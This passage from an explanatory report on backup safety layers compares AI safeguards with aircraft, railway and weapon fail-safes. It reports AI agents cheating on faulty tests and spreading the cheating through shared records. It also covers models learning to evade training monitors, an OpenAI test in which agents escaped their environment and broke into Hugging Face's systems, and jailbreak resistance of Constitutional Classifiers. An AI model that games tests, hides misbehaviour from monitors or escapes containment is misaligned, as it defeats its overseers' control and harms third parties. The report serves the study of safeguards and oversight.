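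Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each other's work. Of the agents who saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the others did.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread through the record. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat there, 59 went on to cheat. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers but did not share their failure, perhaps because it had a different task.

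Limiting what a standby layer inherits can make it less likely to fail together with the first layer. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. A fallback agent that receives the full history of a failed run may therefore be more likely to repeat the failure than one that starts clean, although the clean agent will know less about what went wrong.

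Vaid did not test a standby safety layer, and the experiments were narrow. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A backup built on a similar model might therefore have resisted the spread of cheating.

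### Seven alignment techniques side by side

The evidence so far concerns mistakes on tasks that researchers can score. No comparable record of failures exists for the training methods meant to keep future models from causing a catastrophe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) tried to assess by reasoning how much the failures of such methods would overlap. They asked which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques.

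Three of the techniques are easy to add to companies' existing model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to favour the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model rates the outputs, following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

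The other four differ more from one another. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

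The table below gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

| Technique | Costs too much to adopt | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Deception early in training | Collusion between AI systems | Emergent misalignment | Checking a task is as hard as doing it | Training generalises dangerously |
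|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

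The three cheap techniques fail under the same conditions, except that RLHF isn't vulnerable to collusion because people do the rating. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone is very risky. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times, and if they were perfectly correlated, once in ten. Even a β of 0.1 would raise the chance of all ten failing together to about one in 100, so partial correlation is enough to remove most of the promised safety.

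They consider pairing debate with representation engineering more promising, since each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Dangerous generalisation would remain a risk, and they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, such as a training method that makes models less likely to resist shutdown, in case that resistance becomes a serious problem. Such a method would be a slow standby layer, because the developer would have to train a new model before it could take effect.

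The table is a set of judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. A "yes" means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with matching rows could still rarely fail together. Some entries also differ from the text. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, they mark capability gains as unclear in the table but count them as a failure mode in the text. They also leave out monitoring and other controls that act from outside the model, which include most standby layers. Their comparison is a good reason not to count RLHF and RLAIF as two layers, but it does not provide a value for β.

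### Whether people make a better backup

People might be a better check on AI than another AI would be. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that people and AI err for different reasons. People get tired, overlook things while concentrating on something else, and grow used to small departures from the rules. A language model doesn't tire and can apply the same check at any hour. In Radpour's example, a laboratory researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. Together they would miss 6%, while the researcher alone would miss 20%.

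The 6% comes from multiplying 0.2 by 0.3, which assumes that human and AI errors are independent. Radpour does not measure the correlation between them, on which the argument depends. If ρ were 0.3, Gorbett and colleagues' formula would put the joint misses at about 11.5%, still a large improvement on 20%. Radpour also cites clinical studies in which adding AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a real benefit but a much smaller one than simple multiplication might suggest.

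Some indirect evidence suggests that people are more varied than models. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats people as interchangeable and takes the majority of the same pool as the right answer, which probably makes the figure for people too high. It also compares people with each other, not with AI. People can also make the same mistakes as each other, as some of the 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

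A human check can also lose its independence in use. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous errors arise when people defer to a wrong answer from the AI. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first, or reads only its summary of the case, may simply repeat the mistake. Asking the reviewer to decide before seeing the verdict would help, but it takes longer, and an operator that handles thousands of cases a day may not have the time.

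### Lowering β and what it costs

Some kinds of variety are easy to add but do little to make failures independent. Kohli changed the wording of the instructions and the order of the answers, and the panel stayed at about two independent votes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Producing extra versions used to be the main expense, since N independent programs cost around N times as much as one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). AI has made extra versions much cheaper, but versions generated by one model share many faults.

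A backup from a different developer usually helps, though not always by much. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. For layers that each fail 1% of the time, that difference would cut joint failures by about a third. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and each of the three most similar pairs of judges came from two different companies. The operator also has to pay a second supplier, let it see customers' data and keep up with two sets of updates. The operator will learn more by measuring how much the two layers' misses overlap on its own requests than by checking which companies made them.

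Training the two layers on different data may further reduce the chance that they fail together, especially if a second team chooses the examples without seeing the first team's list. If the model's refusals and the classifier both rely on one list of hazards, a hazard missing from it can get past both. Writing a second list takes experts' time, and they may still overlook the same hazard if they have read the same literature as the first team.

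A backup that works on a different principle is likely to reduce joint failures the most. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to software versions that teams develop by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures can be rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently. For example, a limit on an agent's spending applies however a request is worded, and cutting off its network access does not require another model to recognise that its plan is harmful.

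A fairly crude backup can be the better choice if it fails independently of the first layer. Suppose the first layer fails once in 100 times. If a second layer is just as accurate but shares half of those failures, both fail together about once in 200 times. If the backup is instead a simple mechanism that fails one time in five, but independently, both fail together once in 500 times. But simple mechanisms cover fewer harms. For example, a spending limit will not stop a chatbot from giving one dangerous answer.

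Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that combined similar programs with a different kind of backup. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures that still allowed a safe landing. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden turned red when two programs disagreed. Both backups worked without identifying which program was right, but only a disagreement triggered them, so a mistake that the two programs shared would have gone unnoticed.

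## Keeping the backup out of normal operation

Even a backup that fails independently of the first layer can cause trouble every day if it interferes with ordinary work. Mauser avoided this by leaving a gap at the third lug, though the gap would allow a hard impact if the bolt ever broke loose. The alternative is to let the backup carry part of the load all the time, as the rib does on a Danish Krag. Designers of AI safeguards face the same choice for each layer they add. Aircraft engineers have faced it many times, and their patents and safety orders show the drawbacks of each option.

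### Second load paths on aircraft

A jet engine hangs from the wing on links, short metal bars with a pin through each end. Almost all engine mounts have a backup that keeps the engine on the aircraft if a link breaks. *Fail-safe mount system*, a patent application that uses a Boeing 777 engine as its worked example, describes backup parts called "catcher links". Their holes are about 0.25 or 0.40 inch (6 or 10 millimetres) wider than the pins inside them, so they carry no load in normal flight. If a working link breaks, the engine shifts until a pin meets the edge of its hole in a catcher link, which then takes the load.

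Engineers leave the gap partly to spare the catcher links unnecessary wear and partly so that they can calculate the forces. Seen from behind, an engine can move up and down, move sideways or rotate. Three links are just enough to prevent these movements, and three balance equations give the force in each link. With a fourth tight link, the equations no longer have a single solution. The forces then depend on how stiff each link is, how exactly it fits and how much the engine has expanded in the heat. A link that is slightly too short may carry far more than its share. In the 777 design, only one catcher link engages after a failure, so the mount never has more than three loaded links.

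An idle part can still add weight and need maintenance. The more common kind of backup, which relies on the structure of the thrust reverser, adds about 200 pounds to engines that weigh over 20,000. Catcher links weigh much less, but in one earlier design they were free to vibrate, and their bearings needed frequent maintenance. The 777 mount therefore includes an arm that never carries engine load and only holds a catcher link steady.

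Other designs share the load. *Fail-safe aircraft engine mounting system* describes the usual practice of pairing the links that carry an engine's thrust, so that one can continue if the other fails, and notes that the second link adds significant weight. According to SAE International's *AIR6226 Trimmable Horizontal Stabilizer Actuator Structural Load Path Integrity Monitoring Principles* (2014), most stabiliser actuators, the motor-driven screws that tilt the horizontal surface at an aircraft's tail, have two load paths, and the second is either normally unloaded or shares the load with the first. When the paths share the load, there is no gap to close if one breaks, and engineers can be more confident that the second path works because it is in daily use. But both paths then wear together, which brings back some of the common-cause problem.

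### Showing that the backup has taken the load

A small gap makes the handover easy to miss. Hodgkinson's Rolls-Royce patent, *Engine mount including engine mount failure indicator*, describes a jet engine that drops about five millimetres onto its backup links when a main link breaks. On an engine that large, nobody may notice the drop unless the engine also starts to vibrate. In Hodgkinson's design, the falling engine pulls a wire that releases a spring-loaded piston, which pops up through the outer casing where an inspector can see it.

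Someone has to notice when the second path engages, because the aircraft then has no backup and the second path may not last long. *Airworthiness Directives*, an American safety order on stabiliser actuators, warns that the upper second path can carry the load only for a limited time. If it engages and fails before anyone notices, the pilots will probably lose control. Engine mounts have had a similar problem. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0089* (2022), an order from the European aviation safety agency, concerns a backup lug on Airbus A321 engines that might not hold from one scheduled inspection to the next. EASA told airlines to check the lug's clearance and pin at least every 11,000 flights.

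Engineers expected the stabiliser actuator on the Airbus A330 and A340 to stall when its second path engaged, which would alert the crew. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0169* (2025) reports that in tests the upper second path could engage without a stall, leaving the crew with no warning. Airbus designed an electrical load sensor to provide the missing warning, but airlines could not install it on some aircraft by following the original instructions, and EASA has had to replace its 2022 order twice. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025) estimates that the work affects 120 aircraft in the United States and costs up to about $72,000 for each.

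There are several ways to detect the handover. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) covers electrical detectors that can be fitted to the lower second path on these Airbus models. Cyrot (2018), in *Horizontal stabilizer trim actuator failure detection system and method using position sensors*, uses position sensors. The gap in the second path lets it hold the tail surface only loosely, so the sensors can detect when the tight first path has failed.

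The looseness can also make the tail surface flutter. *Trimmable Horizontal Stabiliser Actuator Secondary Load Path Detector* (Abdul Bari and Amaral, 2024) proposes a solution to both problems. The clearance in its example is about four millimetres. When the second path engages, the clearance closes on one side and widens on the other, and a spring pushes a lock into the wider side. The lock removes the looseness and presses a switch that reports the handover. Aviation rules require the detector to be checkable too, so mechanics can pull the lock back with a tool to check that it moves and that the switch works.

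Like the safety lug, these second load paths engage without a detector, but they need one afterwards so that somebody knows to repair the first path. The same applies to a spending limit on an AI agent. If the limit stops a runaway job and the scheduling software restarts it, the limit has worked, but the operator does not know that something is wrong.

### The cost of false trips

A third lug that carried load would push the bolt off centre with every shot. Similarly, a safeguard that acts on ordinary requests to an AI service may block harmless ones, delay answers, use computing power or interfere with the main model.

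Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so a classifier that waited for the complete answer would delay them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, avoided this by training their output classifier to judge the text after every token (a word or part of a word) and to cut the answer off if it became harmful. The cut-off can fail even when the classifier works. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

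False trips are harder to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so each day it flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of its flags are false trips, even though it classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly.

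In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share s of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the proportion of flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Catching every harmful request would add only five correct flags a day, so this proportion would hardly change. Halving f would raise the proportion from 0.9% to 1.9%. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to reduce f to about 1 in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of its original value. The result depends heavily on π, which is assumed here, and a real service may receive far more or far fewer harmful requests.

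A classifier can be worth having even if 99% of its trips are false. This one inconveniences about 105 people for each harmful request it stops. If the inconvenience is a refusal and the harm is help with a biological weapon, most people would probably accept that. But if a person has to spend two minutes on every flag, the operator needs about 42 full-time reviewers, and if every flag shuts the service down, the service can't operate. More drastic responses need rarer false trips, so shutdown belongs in a standby layer with a wide gap.

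A wide gap also has a drawback, because it allows more damage before the backup acts. A spending limit set at ten times the cost of a normal job will rarely stop legitimate work, but a runaway agent can spend that much before the limit stops it.

### Escalating instead of refusing

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented attempt to limit the extra refusals and computing that a working layer adds. The classifiers are trained on examples that AI models generate from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that resisted attack well but refused far too many requests. Their improved version blocked over 95% of attempts to get around the model's training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 extra refusals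 a day in the example above, and required 23.7% more computing.

The next generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), checks requests in stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a request up to a manager. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't bother the user.

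Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%, so about 99% of escalations ended without a refusal. At those rates, 10 million requests would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of those requests were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be of harmless requests. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

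The table shows the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. An attack counts as a serious weakness if, on more than five of eight dangerous questions, it obtained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
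| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the overall change as an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall came from something other than the stages, perhaps different training or thresholds. Adding a first stage to the single classifier left refusals almost unchanged, and replacing that stage with a probe raised them slightly. Staging mainly reduced computation, though a newer second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction within the 5.4-fold drop between the second and third rows.

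The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance. However, the testers worked for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a method that got all eight questions answered in comparable detail, which is encouraging.

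The probe examines every exchange, so staging doesn't make the classifier a standby layer. Only the second stage, which takes more compute, stays out of normal operation. The probe also depends closely on the main model because it reads that model's internal activity. A developer who changes the model will probably have to train a new probe, whereas a separate classifier that reads only text may still work.

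### The backup that Uber switched off

An operator that worries too much about interference can end up with no backup. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had a factory system that could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's own driving system was in control.

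The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the companies' reasons in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Both systems had radars on the same frequencies and were likely to misread the signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber limited its own system's emergency braking too, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior," according to the agency's preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018).

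Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Avoiding her still required harder braking than the design allowed, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

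That left the person in the driver's seat as the only backup. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, the car would have missed her, because braking gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour, compared with the real car's 39. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but even a much less effective system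 would have given her a better chance than a disabled one.

The NTSB faulted Uber for disabling Volvo's system without replacing everything that system could do, not for taking control of the brakes in itself. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warnings and braking available while its own system was driving, which shows that the conflict could have been solved.

AI developers can avoid conflicts over which safeguard takes priority by letting any safeguard stop an action and none override another's stop. The drawback is more false stops, since two safeguards that each wrongly stop 0.1% of actions can together wrongly stop up to 0.2%. If a safeguard has to be off, the operator should decide beforehand what will replace it. Testers, for instance, often need to see what a model can do without its usual restrictions, but the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise showed the risk of running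 such a test with an open internet connection.

### Monitors held out of training

A safeguard can also interfere with a model before anyone uses it. Suppose a developer has a monitor that looks for bad behaviour in the records of a model's work, and during training lowers the model's reward each time the monitor flags something. Training might then make the model behave better, or it might make the bad behaviour harder for the monitor to detect. Either change raises the reward, because the penalty depends only on the flag.

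The number of flags can't show whether training made the model misbehave less or made its misbehavior harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 test runs and the monitor catches 80 of them, with no false alarms. After training, the monitor flags only 4 runs in 1,000. If it still catches 80% of bad runs, only 5 remain and the training has worked very well. But there could also be 60 bad runs, 56 of which now look harmless to the monitor.

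A second monitor that played no part in training could distinguish these cases. If it also catches 80% of bad runs, it will flag about 4 in the first case and 48 in the second. Keeping this monitor out of training corresponds to Mauser's gap, and it gives the model less opportunity to adapt to the monitor. The method works only if the two monitors don't share blind spots.

The main objection to keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training is that it wastes safety information. Those verdicts may be the developer's best evidence of what a model does wrong, and without them, faults could remain in a model that millions of people will use. If the monitor is accurate and hard to fool, training on its verdicts might prevent more harm than the information lost by doing so would have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a related use, in which classifier signals would directly influence the text a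 model produces. Connecting the classifier to the model this closely is easier to defend when the aim, as in their work, is to stop users who disguise harmful requests. It is riskier when a monitor is meant to detect whether the model itself is hiding something.

Staff can act on a held-out monitor's verdicts without using them in training. They can investigate what it finds and fix the cause, such as a faulty test that rewards cheating, or they can refuse to release the model. Rejecting models until one passes puts some pressure on the monitor, but far less than training does. Choosing one of eight finished models passes on at most three bits of information from the monitor (log₂ 8), while training on a yes-or-no verdict for each of a million runs could pass on up to a million bits.

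A developer with several monitors can therefore train on some and hold out at least one that works differently. The best one to hold out is the one that triggers a standby layer such as shutdown, because if training teaches a model to avoid being flagged by that monitor, the layer may never engage, however well it works.

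## Noticing the failure and handing over in time

When the front lugs of a Gewehr 98 break, the gas pushes the bolt back onto the safety lug, and nobody has to notice the failure. Almost every standby layer in an AI deployment is instead a switched backup. A monitor or a person has to detect the first layer's failure, someone has to decide what to do, and the response has to take effect before the harm occurs. A shutdown procedure that works perfectly is no use if one of those steps goes wrong.

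### What a missed alarm does to the numbers

Let p₁ be the probability that the first layer fails, and p₂ the probability that the backup fails when called on. Let c be the chance that someone or something notices the first failure and completes the handover in time. The backup then prevents the harm with probability c(1 − p₂), which leaves

loss = p₁(1 − c(1 − p₂))

If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.01 and the handover is perfect (c = 1), the loss is 0.0001, the usual figure for two independent layers. If c is 0.9, the loss is 0.00109, almost eleven times as high. A better backup would hardly help, since even one that never failed would leave the loss at 0.001. Raising c to 0.99 would cut the loss to about 0.0002.

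Because c and 1 − p₂ are multiplied, a 90% handover to a 99% backup is as good as a 99% handover to a 90% backup. The weaker of the two deserves the effort. In AI deployments, the weaker one is probably the handover, because it has more steps. Suppose an alarm has to go off, the person on call has to see it and judge it correctly, and the resulting command has to work. If each of these four steps succeeds 95% of the time, c is only about 0.81. People on call may also lose their skill when they rarely have to use it.

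Like p₂, c has to be measured on failures the first layer let through, and a monitor with the same blind spots as a classifier may detect few of them.

Even a simple handover can fail. In February 2026, a man fell and was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The stop button was clearly marked, anyone was allowed to press it, and it would presumably have worked at any time.

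### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers often automate the handover with a design called the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026) credits it to Sha in 2001 and describes its spread to flight control and spacecraft. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work and may be too complex to prove safe. A high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify, though it may perform worse. A decision module chooses between them.

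At each step the complex controller proposes an action, and the decision module checks it against the machine's current state. A safe action goes ahead; otherwise the simple controller takes over, and the module can hand control back once the machine has recovered. The decision module is a working layer because it checks every action, while the simple controller is a standby layer.

The simple backup controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the complex controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. For example, a car that drives itself through a city could have a backup that can only pull over and stop.

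The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the simple controller can rescue the machine only from some states. Take a driverless cart heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. A decision module that waited until the wall was 10 metres away could still be too late, because the cart keeps moving between checks and the complex controller may be speeding it up. For a speed v, a braking rate b, a possible acceleration u and a time T between checks, the module has to switch while the wall is still at least this far away:

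vT + ½uT² + (v + uT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the cart may cover before the next check, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed. If the cart can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the module must switch at 11.6 metres if it checks ten times a second, and at 28.4 metres if it checks once a second. At 28.4 metres the complex controller may well have been about to brake anyway, so slow detection also causes more false trips.

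The calculation depends on knowing what the backup can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that a safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves from dry asphalt to a slippery patch. If the cart's brakes lost half their force there, it would need 20 metres to stop, and a module still set for dry ground would switch too late. The same paper warns that two controllers may not be independent, because they may share sensors, power or processors. Engineers have to examine each of these.

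Simplex is harder to apply to a language model. A cart's speed and position show how close it is to a crash, but nobody has an equation for how close a conversation or an agent's plan is to causing harm. *GURU* applies the design to engineering work, where AI agents make proposals, a rules engine checks them, and validated software such as a collision-avoidance algorithm can take over. A chatbot has no proven simple version that could finish its answer safely, so the backup is usually a refusal or a halt. Halting an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records can also do damage.

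### Pulling up an F-16

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a switched backup with a public record of successes. The US Air Force began installing it in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first layer is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target.

According to Air Combat Command, which operates the Air Force's fighters, the software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it briefly takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. It does not need the pilot's consent. An unconscious pilot could not give it, so a backup that required consent would fail for the same reason as the first layer.

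Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's three rules in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not make the aircraft lose control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second is not to interfere with low flying, ground attacks, air combat or close formation. Preventing a collision comes third, even though that is the system's purpose. A system that often took control near the ground would itself be dangerous, and pilots would have good reason to want it switched off.

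The second rule means the system has to act late. An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses about 135 metres of height in a 5-G pull-up, even if it is already upright and reaches 5 G instantly. Each second of delay adds another 100 metres, so waiting one second for a person's approval would increase the height needed by about three-quarters. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one early save the system pulled a pilot out of a steep attack dive a split second before impact.

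Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% describes what the system should be able to do, and a count of saves does not give a value for c without a count of failures. This is still much better evidence than anyone has for the Mauser's third lug.

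Anthropic has built a backup with a similar sequence for its internal tests. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the F-16's system, it acts without waiting for approval. The task is harder in one respect, because the classifier has to recognise an escape attempt from a model's commands rather than compare a flight path with a map. But ending a test by mistake does little harm, so Anthropic can tolerate many more false trips than a fighter pilot could.

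### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its August 2026 technical report gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared service and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out an internal software service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and began fixing it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

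noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first action against Hugging Face at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the company's security team cut off network access. The intrusion had lasted about 108 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its detection to AI tools that sort through security signals and link related ones. Part of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the earlier arrangement was slower.

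When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test environment, and on 20 July it connected that environment to the intrusion, which had ended a week earlier.

OpenAI's detectors raised alarms, so the low value of c came mostly from how people responded to them. The staff on call let the test continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI had also left out the automatic review system it uses in its products. When it later ran that system on some of the agents' records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but a test on records already known to be bad does not show how many false alarms the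 system would raise in daily use.

OpenAI stopped the active tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

Hugging Face's investigation also had a handover problem. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the material was blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

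A smaller harm could take longer to notice. If an agent submitted a false tip through a form on a police website, it would cost almost nothing and break nothing, so neither a spending limit nor a service failure would reveal it. The operator might find out only by searching the agent's records, or when the police complained.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez offers the broadest evidence on how often people or machines stop an AI system that is causing harm. The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop categories. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each sorted the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

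In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A response after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez records no stop.

Institutions were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew products, platforms cut off services, and courts or regulators ordered a halt. An automatic cutoff inside the system caused only the other 32, under 3% of all incidents.

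In 340 of the incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. A stop therefore happened in about 41% of the roughly 580 incidents in which someone or something could have stopped the system. This is probably too low an estimate of c for stops in general, because a stop that prevents all harm rarely makes the news. Perez also counted many disputed cases as "available but not used". On the other hand, a court order can count as a stop even if it comes far too late for the first victims.

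In the remaining 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. The table shows what was missing.

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technical means missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For systems that act with little supervision, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

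The finding that authority was usually missing also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases that lacked authority. If all 331 counted as technical gaps, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 28%. That assumption is extreme, since some might have counted as legal gaps without the rule. Perez's own check reclassified only 78 cases and left the share at 68% or more.

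The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Perez reviewed 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The models came from rival companies but had made the same mistakes, as one would expect from the research on correlated errors.

### What the law requires

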